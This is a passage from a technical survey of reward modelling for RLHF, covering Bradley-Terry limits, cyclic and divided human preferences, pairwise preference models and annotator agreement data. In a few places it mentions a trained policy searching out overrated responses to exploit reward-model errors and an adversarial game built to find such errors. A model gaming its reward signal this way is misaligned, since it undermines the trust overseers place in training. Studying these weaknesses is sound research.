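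They also prove that, under strict conditions, a model which agrees with almost all of the annotators' labels must agree with most of the true order. To guarantee 86% agreement with the true order, for example, the model may have to match 99.95% of the labels, and the annotators may have to be right at least 99.5% of the time on 95% of pairs. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, so the guarantee doesn't apply to data of that kind.

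Order is also not enough for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The policy that maximises the penalised reward is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the price $\beta$. The sizes of the gaps matter even without a penalty if the policy can't simply produce the best response every time. Suppose one policy always gives a middling answer, and another gives the best answer half the time and the worst answer otherwise. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 the two policies have the same average. With scores of 4, 1 and 0, which have the same order, the second policy is ahead.

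*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions preferences must meet for such averages to make sense. Four of them go back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. People must be able to compare any two options (completeness), and their preferences must not run in a circle (transitivity). Mixing two options with the same third one must not change which is better (independence). When one option ranks between two others, some mixture of those two must be exactly as good as it (continuity). If all four hold, there is a score whose average ranks every gamble correctly, and it is unique apart from its zero and its unit. A fifth condition concerns rewards that build up over time, so it matters little when the reward comes once, at the end of a response. For language models, transitivity and completeness are the conditions most in doubt.

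### The cycle criterion

Write $\ell_{AB}$ for the log-odds that people prefer A to B. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves that a single score can reproduce a connected set of comparisons if and only if the log-odds sum to zero round every cycle. One direction is simple arithmetic. Under Bradley-Terry each log-odds is a difference between two scores, and round a cycle the differences cancel:

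$$\ell_{AB}+\ell_{BC}+\ell_{CA}=(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0.$$

For the other direction, we can set C's score to zero and give every other response the sum of the log-odds along any chain of comparisons from it to C. If every cycle sums to zero, all chains from a response to C give the same score, because going out along one chain and back along another with a different sum would form a cycle with a nonzero sum.

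For ten responses, this condition requires the log-odds to satisfy 36 separate equations, because there are 45 pairs but only nine independent score differences. Real preferences are unlikely to satisfy them all exactly, so how large the misfit is matters more than whether there is one. A dataset in which each response appears only once contains no cycles, so it can't be used to detect misfit at the level of individual responses.

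The worst case for a single score is a cycle of preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. The log-odds for each pair are 0.847, so they sum to 2.54 around the cycle. If the three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, because A's wins over B raise its score exactly as much as its losses to C lower it. The average loss is 0.693, the same as for a coin toss, while a model that predicted 70% for each pair would reach 0.611.

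Now suppose that 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C. The majorities form a consistent ranking, but no set of scores matches all three log-odds. If A scores 0.405 (the log-odds of 60%) above B, and B scores 0.405 above C, then A scores 0.811 above C, which implies that 69% prefer A to C. The best-fitting scores for A, B and C are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27.

| | Cycle: people | Cycle: best scores | Ranking: people | Ranking: best scores |
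|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 70% | 50% | 60% | 56.7% |
| Prefer B to C | 70% | 50% | 60% | 56.7% |
| Prefer A to C | 30% | 50% | 60% | 63.3% |
| Average loss | 0.611 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.675 |

In the second case, every probability implied by the score is off by about 3 percentage points, but the score still ranks the responses correctly and its loss is only 0.002 above the minimum. The two cases differ in how much of the pattern is cyclic. Any set of log-odds splits into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part that they cannot. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that, for small log-odds, the extra loss is about one eighth of the average squared log-odds in the cyclic part. This approximation gives 0.090 for the first case and 0.0023 for the second, compared with true values of 0.082 and 0.0022. The paper also finds a small cyclic part in human votes from Chatbot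 Arena.

### A correct majority on every pair and a wrong ranking

Even a small cyclic part can put the wrong response first when the top responses are close. This happened in the earlier example, where the log-odds were $\varepsilon$ for A over B, $\varepsilon$ for A over C and $5\varepsilon$ for B over C, and the fitted scores put B first. The sum round the cycle from A to B to C and back is $\varepsilon+5\varepsilon-\varepsilon=5\varepsilon$. Scores can't represent a nonzero sum round a cycle, so with equally common pairs and small log-odds the fit subtracts a third of it, $5\varepsilon/3$, from each step. That leaves $-2\varepsilon/3$ for A over B, which ranks B above A.

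*Attention Limited Reward Learning* explains how correct but uneven majorities could arise from limited attention. In its model, the log-odds are the true difference in reward, multiplied by how easily annotators can notice that difference, plus a default preference:

$$\ell_{ij}=\eta_{ij}+a_{ij}(R_i-R_j).$$

The default $\eta_{ij}$ covers effects such as position or format. In the example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and there is no default. The multipliers $a_{ij}$ are $\varepsilon$ for A and B, $\varepsilon/2$ for A and C, and $5\varepsilon$ for B and C. A is the best response, but its advantages are hard to see. If annotators noticed every difference equally well, the multiplier would only rescale the rewards, and the scores would rank the responses correctly.

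A model that learned each pair separately would get all three majorities right here, so this mistake comes from using a single score. Other problems in the same theory come from the labels, and no model can remove them. If annotators always lean towards concise answers, that preference may behave like a score. The data then pass the cycle test, and the reward model learns a mixture of quality and brevity that appears to fit the data perfectly.

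An even split of votes is ambiguous for a similar reason. The two responses may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that few people notice. By the paper's lower bound, a test needs at least 4 independent labels to identify the better response with at most a 5% chance of error, if the true gap has its full effect on the log-odds and that effect is 1. If low attention reduces the effect to 0.1, the test needs at least 325.

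Response times may help to separate these cases. The paper analyses 31,854 choices in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A choice carried about 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits. Judging angles differs from judging answers, but annotation platforms could easily record response times.

### Pooling people who disagree

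Ordinary disagreement can produce a ranking that departs from the majorities, even without unequal attention. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what they call *hidden context*, which is anything that affects the labels but isn't in the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity and the instruction the annotator received. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for instance, combines comparisons based on helpfulness with comparisons based on harmlessness.

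They prove that Bradley-Terry training then ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that people prefer a response to each of the others. The name comes from a voting rule that awards points by position. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a small penalty on large scores, and a model flexible enough to give any response any score.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other two, and A wins 60% of its comparisons on average. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%, so the fitted score puts B first.

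This isn't obviously a mistake, since B is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 40%. But A would come first if the dataset left C out. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a learned reward depends on which responses the training data contain, because each score is an implicit comparison with those responses.

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If A's supporters pretend to rank C above B, the average for B falls to 40%, and A comes first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues draw this conclusion from standard results in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences.

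Comparisons also don't record how much is at stake for each person. One of the paper's examples is a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which support low-income students, so the reward model learns to penalise the subject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving the grants out is worth 1 point to 80% of users and mentioning them is worth 10 points to the other 20%. Mentioning them has the higher average benefit, 2 points against 0.8, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving them out. Regression on ratings would learn the averages and give the higher score to mentioning them, but only if people report their benefits on a common scale, and strict and lenient raters don't.

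As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context may matter. On the HH-RLHF data, their models identified responses for which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Penalising responses with uncertain scores also made the reward model less likely to prefer *jailbroken* responses, in which a chatbot complies with a harmful request.

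### Values without a common scale

Borda counts and averages both assume that any two options can be compared. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that some values can't be measured against each other. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country and facing a severe risk of poverty, or emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may find neither option better and yet not regard them as equally good. Philosophers call this a *preferential gap*.

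A small improvement to one answer shows the difference between a gap and a tie. Suppose people split evenly between a blunt but thorough answer A and a kind but less complete answer B. Fixing a minor fault in A gives A+, which 70% of people prefer to A. A scalar model with equal scores for A and B must predict that 70% also prefer A+ to B. But if the choice is hard because people must weigh bluntness against kindness, the split between A+ and B may stay close to even. If it is exactly even, the log-odds round the cycle from A+ to A to B and back are 0.847, 0 and 0, which don't sum to zero as the scalar model requires.

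Tan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have incomplete preferences of this kind. They suggest giving each option several separate values or a range, instead of a single value, so that a system can recognise a hard choice. But they concede that utility functions are useful because they are compact. A complete list of comparisons would be enormous and give little guidance about new options.

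This objection applies equally to models that predict a preference for each pair. Their probabilities for A and B add up to one, so a prediction of 50% might mean a tie, a gap or a divided population. The distinction is already lost when annotators have to pick one of the two responses.

### Models that compare pairs directly

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes the prompt and both responses and predicts the probability $\mathcal{P}(y\succ y'\mid x)$ that a random person prefers the first. Its predictions don't have to come from scores, so it can represent the 70% cycle exactly.

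The policy then needs a new objective, because there is no score to maximise. Munos and colleagues treat training as a game between two policies, in which each tries to produce the response that people prefer:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi').$$

The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. In the 70% cycle, the equilibrium chooses each response a third of the time. Against that mixture, A wins 70% of its comparisons with B, 30% with C and 50% with another copy of A, for an average of 50%. B and C also average 50%. A policy that always chose A would lose to C 70% of the time. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of its current and starting versions. They prove that, in a simplified setting, it converges to the equilibrium of a game with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

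Comparing ten responses directly in pairs takes 45 model runs, or 90 if the model reads each pair in both orders to cancel out position bias, whereas a scalar model needs ten runs to score them all.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, keep the lower cost by giving each response a vector instead of a single number. In their *general preference model*, the network processes each response once, and a simple formula then compares any two vectors. With two numbers per response, $v_i=(a_i,b_i)$, the log-odds are

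$$\ell_{ij}=a_ib_j-b_ia_j.$$

Swapping the two responses flips the sign of the log-odds, so the predicted preference doesn't depend on their order. If every $b$ equals 1, the formula reduces to $a_i-a_j$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Three arrows of length 0.989, placed on a plane at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, reproduce the 70% cycle. The log-odds between two arrows are the product of their lengths and the sine of the angle between them, which gives 0.847 for A over B, B over C and C over A.

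Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with $2k$ entries can represent any pattern of log-odds among $k$ responses. This doesn't imply that training will find the right vectors, or that they will generalise to new responses.

With a fixed number of dimensions, the model can't represent some simple patterns. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a response that beats every member of a cycle. For example, a correct answer might beat several flawed ones that beat one another in a cycle. This is impossible on a plane, because an arrow beats only those that lie less than 180° anticlockwise from it. All the flawed answers would have to fit into one half of the plane, where arrows beat each other in a consistent order and so can't form a cycle. More dimensions solve the problem for some cycles, but Huang and colleagues prove that for every fixed number of dimensions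 there is a cycle for which the model can't represent such a winner.

Their solution adds a scalar score to the vector comparison:

$$\ell_{ij}=(r_i-r_j)+v_i^{\top}Wv_j,$$

where swapping the responses flips the sign of the second term, as in Zhang and colleagues' model. In the 70% cycle with arrows of length 0.989, the second term can never exceed 0.98. A correct answer with a score 2 points above the rest and an arrow of the same length therefore beats each of them with log-odds of at least 1.02, or a probability of at least 73%. The model still processes each response only once.

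The split relies on a mathematical result about games, which shows that any pattern of this type divides into a transitive part and a cyclic part. The transitive part is each response's average log-odds against a reference population of responses, so the division depends on the choice of population, much as a Borda count does. In the case with three 60% majorities, the transitive part gives scores of 0.27, 0 and −0.27, the same as the small-log-odds formula for the best Bradley-Terry fit.

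### What the extra freedom costs

A model that can represent more patterns usually needs more data to find the right one. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) study a toy case where $n$ annotators compare each pair of $K$ responses. The true preference probabilities depend on rewards through a linear formula, $\mathcal{P}_{ij}=\tfrac12+r_i-r_j$, instead of the logistic one. One estimator uses only the observed share of votes for each pair. The other first estimates a reward for each response from all its comparisons.

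With probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest error over all pairs stays below these bounds, where $M=K(K-1)/2$ is the number of pairs:

$$\text{separate pairs: }\sqrt{\frac{\log(2M/\delta)}{2n}}\qquad\text{rewards: }\sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\log(2K/\delta)}{nK^2}}.$$

The error bound for separate pairwise estimates is larger than the bound for scalar rewards by a factor of order $\sqrt K$, because each reward uses $K-1$ sets of comparisons and each separate estimate uses only one. With 100 annotations per pair and $\delta=0.05$, the bound for separate estimates is 0.19 for ten responses and 0.25 for a hundred, while the bound for scalar rewards is 0.10 for ten and 0.04 for a hundred. A policy that searches for overrated responses would then have larger errors to exploit in the more flexible model, which estimates each pair separately.

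This comparison favours the reward estimator, since the toy case assumes that true scores exist. If they don't, the reward estimator has an error that more data can't remove. In the 70% cycle, it predicts 50% for every pair, an error of 20 percentage points. The error bound for estimating each pair separately falls below that after 60 annotations per pair. The argument also compares upper bounds, which may not be equally tight, and it doesn't apply directly to Zhang and colleagues' model, which uses vectors to share information across pairs. Still, most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so some sharing across pairs is unavoidable.

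In the paper's main experiment, Formenti and colleagues searched for errors in general preference models. They trained five of these models on separate parts of a dataset, with another language model in place of human annotators. On held-out pairs, the five models' average prediction was wrong 24.3% of the time, and 40.6% of the time on the tenth of pairs where they disagreed most. The team then trained two language models in a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The first writes an answer on which the five should agree, and the second writes a rival answer meant to make them disagree. Training raised the share of comparisons that were both wrong and flagged for high disagreement from 4.4% to 9.6%. The experiment shows that a search can find errors in general preference models, but it included no scalar models for comparison, so it doesn't test the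 $\sqrt K$ argument.

### What to maximise when preferences form a cycle

Bowling and colleagues maintain that no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences. On that view, a reward model's inability to represent a cycle is not a defect, because someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A hasn't said what they want. This is plausible for a single person but not for a group, because majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. If a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A.

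Munos and colleagues argue that a Nash equilibrium suits such a population better than a reward does. In their example, three types of people, in nearly equal numbers, produce a similar cycle. If one type is slightly rarer than the others, a reward model scores one response slightly higher, and a policy that maximises the score always chooses that response. If the same type is slightly more common, the policy switches entirely to another response. The equilibrium changes only a little and still chooses all three responses about equally often.

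The penalty in ordinary RLHF reduces this contrast. If the rare type makes up 32.3% of people and the other two 33.8% each, the best-fitting scores are only about 0.01 apart. With $\beta=0.1$ and a starting policy that chooses the three responses equally often, the trained policy chooses them about 37%, 33% and 30% of the time. The sudden switch appears only when the penalty is very weak compared with the score gaps.

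The equilibrium does not always protect minorities either. When 60% of people rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, response A beats each of the others in a majority vote. The equilibrium is therefore to always choose A, even though 40% of people rank it last. The Bradley-Terry score is highest for B, which nobody ranks last.

Maximising the average score and maximising the chance of winning a comparison can favour different policies even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, as Munos and colleagues also point out. Suppose one policy always gives a response that scores 1, while another gives a response that scores 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The second policy's occasional high scores give it the higher average, 2 against 1, but people prefer its response in only about 42% of comparisons.

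A developer using a preference model must therefore choose how to combine its pairwise comparisons, a choice that is already built into a reward model. Ranking responses by their average chance of winning is the Borda count again, so the result depends on the pool of rivals. The equilibrium doesn't depend on a pool in this way, but when preferences are cyclic, it gives different answers to the same question on different attempts. Most users would probably welcome that variety in poems, but for medical advice, a fixed answer that loses some comparisons may be better than a random choice that no rival can beat.

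## Whether human judgments fit a single score

These limits matter more the further real judgments depart from a single score. Cycles can be detected reliably only where people have judged the same overlapping pairs many times. Preference datasets for reward models rarely contain such pairs, so the best measurement comes from votes comparing whole language models.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

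In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Wenqian Xing analysed 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models. Xing dropped ties (31% of the votes), kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, and then kept the largest group of models connected by these pairs. That left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. If each model has a single score, the 32 scores have only 31 independent differences, so the log-odds of one model beating the other across the 74 pairs could depart from those differences in 43 independent ways.

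To split the votes, Xing turned each pair's win rate into log-odds and fitted 32 scores so that their differences matched these log-odds as closely as possible, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. The score differences explained 95.8% of the total squared log-odds. The remaining 4.2% is the cyclic part.

Some cyclic part would appear even if true scores existed, because a hundred votes give only a rough win rate. Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model and used it to simulate the same number of votes on each pair, 2,000 times. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and reached the observed 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them (p = 0.008), so sampling noise is unlikely to explain all of the observed share.

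The loss from using scores is still tiny. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, on a scale where always predicting 50% loses 1 bit. Noise probably accounts for more than half of this loss, and Xing's rough correction for it leaves 0.0013 bits. For nearly even pairs, a loss of 0.0013 bits corresponds to predictions that are off by about 2 percentage points.

The excess over noise also appeared when Xing required at least 50 or 200 votes per pair. It weakened when ties counted as half a win for each model (p = 0.06), and was no longer significant when the analysis also included pairs with fewer votes. Xing suggests that uninformative votes dilute the effect. But ties are also judgments, so the evidence for cycles is less secure than the main test implies. No single cycle of three models was distinguishable from chance, given the number of possible cycles.

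The votes also pool many people and many prompts, which can create cycles that aren't in any one person's preferences. Even if everyone agrees about every answer, models that rank differently on code, poems and advice can form a cycle in the pooled votes. A reward model could still represent those preferences, because it scores each answer separately for its prompt. Pooling can also hide cycles that run in opposite directions on different prompts. The 4.2% therefore doesn't measure how cyclic one person's preferences are among answers to one prompt.

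### The shortage of data on single answers

There is little direct evidence on whether human preferences among single answers form cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers, but they tested transitivity only in language models acting as judges. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports more cycles in language models' own choices than sampling noise would explain, even with the prompt and the order of presentation fixed. These cycles matter for datasets with AI-generated labels, but they aren't evidence about people.

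Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the general preference model, built a dataset of cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses that GPT-4 rated on several criteria. They changed the criterion from one pair to the next, so A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on honesty. The dataset can be used to test whether a model can learn cyclic preferences, but not to measure how often people have them.

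Data cleaning can also remove cycles before anyone counts them. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or down-weights labels that form cycles and contradict a reward model trained to match human-verified data. If that reward model gives scalar scores, the cleaned data will fit a single score better than the original judgments did.

### How often annotators agree

Agreement between annotators is much easier to measure than whether their judgments fit a single score. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which trained experts and an external group judged the same 209 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, so in most of their disagreements one group called a tie and the other preferred one response.

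Percentages like these depend on how many options annotators have, so the table uses weighted Cohen's kappa, which HelpSteer2-Preference reported. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Dataset | Labels included | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | All comparisons | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | All helpfulness ratings, converted to preferences | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Comparisons before filtering | 0.489 |
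| HelpSteer2-Preference | Comparisons after filtering | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Comparisons after filtering | 0.890 |

The high figures come after developers have removed much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues filtered HelpSteer3-Preference in the same way as HelpSteer2-Preference. They reasoned that if annotators still disagreed widely on a task, either the task was too subjective or annotators had missed something important. The filter removes both kinds of task, although they call for different treatment.

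### Why annotators split

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual judgments in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all the judgments were ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

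The team then read samples of these pairs to find the causes, and often found more than one per pair. Length was the most common, appearing in 38% of the sampled pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one pair, the two responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting was a cause in 20% and 32% of pairs respectively, prompts with several reasonable interpretations in 20% and 22%, and errors in a response in 14% and 24%. Refusals mattered mainly in MultiPref, where 20% of the sampled pairs involved two different ways of refusing.

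Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes and not annotator mistakes. That is plausible, but the researchers judged the causes themselves, and their agreement with each other was moderate (a kappa of about 0.6). Annotators presumably also agree on many pairs whose responses differ in length, so a difference in length doesn't prove that length caused a disagreement.

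Separating differences in taste from inconsistency requires the same person to judge the same thing twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found such repeats in PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. In 20% of the 683 cases where one person rated two nearly identical items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

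The researchers looked more closely at 44 cases in which the same response to the same prompt had received inconsistent ratings. They judged that 57% involved content, such as greetings, that gave people no basis for a preference. Another 32% involved a conflict between reasonable criteria. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, and may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other. These percentages describe only cases already known to be inconsistent, so they don't imply that most ratings are meaningless.

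Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because consistent annotators tended to give higher harm ratings. The bounded scale may explain part of this link, since someone who rates nearly everything at 100 will look consistent. It is still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

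### What reward models do with split pairs

In theory, a Bradley-Terry model trained on every annotator's label should learn a small score gap between two responses when annotators are evenly split over which is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this with reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They treated a small gap as a sign that people would disagree, and measured how often this method ranked a strongly split pair of responses as more divisive than another pair, where guessing would give 0.5.

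A model trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. Training on every label did not help, with scores of 0.438 and 0.489. It made the MultiPref model less confident in general, rather than only on pairs where annotators disagreed. Even on pairs with broad agreement, the model's average probability for the response it rated higher was 0.67, compared with 0.79 for the model trained on majority labels.

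Even a well-trained model that gives each response a single score can't distinguish a tie between two responses from a sharp division among annotators. The team's alternative, like the models of Siththaranjan and colleagues, predicts a mean and a variance for each response. It scored 0.615 and 0.582 at detecting disagreement among annotators, a modest improvement. On MultiPref, it predicted annotators' choices with 66.4% accuracy, against 66.3% for the ordinary model trained on majority labels. Predicting the variance helps developers find divisive responses but barely changes which response ranks higher.

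Generative judges also tend to pick a winner whether or not annotators agree. In MultiPref, a language model acting as a judge named a winner in 73.8% of pairs where annotators' preferences diverged and in 73.1% of pairs with broad agreement.

### Cycles in one person's choices

Psychologists have studied cycles in one person's preferences for much longer, mostly with gambles. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, started from a rule an employer might use to choose between two job applicants. The employer picks the more intelligent applicant if the difference in test scores is large, and otherwise the more experienced one. If each applicant in a series is slightly more intelligent and less experienced than the one before, this rule favours the earlier applicant in every neighbouring pair but may favour the last over the first.

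Tversky designed five gambles to trigger this pattern. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble added 1/24 to the chance of winning and took 25 cents off the prize, so gamble e offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The expected value rose from $1.46 to $1.83. Participants saw the prizes as numbers but the chances only as sectors of a disc, so small differences in probability were easy to ignore.

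Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and selected the eight whose choices suggested a cycle. They returned weekly for five weeks and chose between each pair of gambles 20 times in all, with unrelated gambles mixed in to hide the repetition. Six of the eight had majority choices that formed a cycle, and the departure from transitivity was statistically significant for five. The table compares one participant's choices with the predictions of the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores.

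| Choice | Participant 1 | Best scores |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 75% | 48% |
| b over c | 85% | 56% |
| c over d | 80% | 48% |
| d over e | 85% | 49% |
| e over a | 85% | 49% |

The scores capture almost none of the information in these choices, unlike in the Arena votes. But Tversky chose both the gambles and the people to produce cycles, and said that the experiment did not address whether preferences are transitive in general. When he tried the same gambles on 36 other students, 13 met the screening criterion. With larger differences in probability between the gambles, only 6 did.

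Later researchers disputed even the original result. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) note that Tversky's statistical analysis did not allow participants to have different true preference orders. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered his data and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals was lacking.

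One problem is that a person's ranking may change between occasions. A mixture of consistent rankings can produce a cycle of majority preferences, just as a group of consistent people can. Every ranking contradicts at least one of the five preferences in the table, so the five percentages can't add up to more than 400 under such a mixture. Participant 1's total is 425 − 15 = 410. This is 10 above the limit, which is well within sampling error with 20 choices per pair.

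Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fit any version of the threshold rule. But Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries for which cycles could be the most common pattern, even after allowing for random but transitive choice. Individual cycles therefore probably exist, but researchers have found them mainly by looking for options likely to produce them.

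An annotator could easily follow a similar rule with chatbot answers, choosing the more accurate one if the difference in accuracy is obvious and the clearer one otherwise. To test this, the same person would have to compare three or more answers to one prompt repeatedly, without remembering earlier choices.

### Four causes of misfit

In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert argues that essentially none of the conditions for a utility function hold in RLHF, since preferences drift, depend on context and can be intransitive. He is probably right that the conditions don't hold exactly, but developers can't tell from this what to change. He leaves open whether disagreement between annotators is noise or signal. It is surely some of both, and how to handle a disagreement depends on its cause.

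Noise is the easiest cause of inconsistent judgments to deal with. If annotators sometimes make random mistakes, extra labels average them out, and a scalar model can still learn the right order. Developers can also build an error rate into the loss, as Christiano and colleagues did. If ratings of a single greeting range from 10 to 100, it is best to leave them out or give them little weight.

When different people want different things, a single score for everyone can't satisfy them all. But a scalar model can give each group its own scores if it also takes information about the user as input. A pairwise model doesn't solve this problem by itself, because it can predict a 60–40 split perfectly without identifying which answer a given user prefers. Using expert annotators may not remove the disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement between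 expert raters in mental-health safety testing to different professional frameworks and norms. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can select one target from several acceptable answers.

One person may also apply different criteria at different times. If the criterion depends on the prompt, such as accuracy for medical questions and style for poems, a scalar model can learn it. If it depends on which two responses are being compared, as in Tversky's rule, reproducing the choices requires a model that compares responses directly. A developer could instead collect a separate rating for each criterion and combine the ratings with fixed weights. This removes the cycles, but it imposes a trade-off that annotators may not have made. Tversky's participants might have accepted the correction, however, since they were almost certain that their preferences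 were transitive.

Occasional lapses in attention only add noise, but if annotators regularly miss subtle errors, a more flexible reward model will learn to miss them too. Fixing this requires better labels. In the angle-judging data that Xing analysed, the effect of the same true difference on choices varied sixfold between people. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't explain all the inconsistency they found, because annotators who passed attention checks were still inconsistent. Such checks catch people who ignore the task, but may miss those who read a long answer carefully and still overlook a false claim. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues made such errors easier to notice by requiring relevant degrees for scientific tasks and software engineering experience for code, and by encouraging annotators to check facts online.

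## Controlled experiments on the training objective

Measuring how much the loss matters requires changing it while keeping the base model, prompts and responses the same. Comparing Bradley-Terry with regression in this way has been difficult because public datasets rarely had both comparisons and ratings. Wang and colleagues tried turning ratings into comparisons early on, but the resulting Bradley-Terry models were weak, perhaps because annotators who rate responses one at a time aren't thinking about which is better.

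### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

For HelpSteer2-Preference (2024), annotators rated both responses in a pair before comparing them. This let Wang and colleagues run what they describe as the first comparison of the two objectives on properly matched data. Every model started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

The test was RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs in four categories. Chat pairs a good answer with a bad one, and Chat-Hard pairs a great answer with a good one. Safety compares refusals with compliance, and Reasoning compares correct with incorrect mathematics and code. The overall score is the average of the four accuracies.

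| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, standard | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
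| Regression first, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The best regression model scored 0.3 points higher than the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch. With this many pairs, sampling error alone is about half a point, so the difference doesn't show that either objective is better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. The standard Bradley-Terry loss ignores the strength of a preference, and it scored 1.2 points lower than the scaled version, which uses it. But the margin loss also uses preference strength and did not improve on the standard loss overall, so how a loss uses that information matters too. The standard loss also had the highest Reasoning score in the table, despite its lower overall score.

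The match wasn't perfect. Filtering removed about a third of the pairs from Bradley-Terry training, and the regression models may have learned from more responses.

Wang and colleagues then combined the objectives because they thought ratings and comparisons contain complementary information. They also expected a model that already predicted helpfulness to be a better starting point, since Bradley-Terry training has a high loss at first. Starting from the helpfulness regression model raised the scaled Bradley-Terry score from 92.7 to 93.7. The standard and margin versions reached 92.7 and 93.0 from the same start, no better than the regression model. The combined model also had more training and two sets of labels, so its advantage may not come from combining the losses.

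In a final step, the team took the change in weights between the regression model and the combined model and extended it in the same direction. This raised the score by 0.4 points to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 models on the RewardBench leaderboard on 1 October 2024. The team tried 29 sizes of extension, and the gain is small enough to be due to chance.

### Ordinary classifiers

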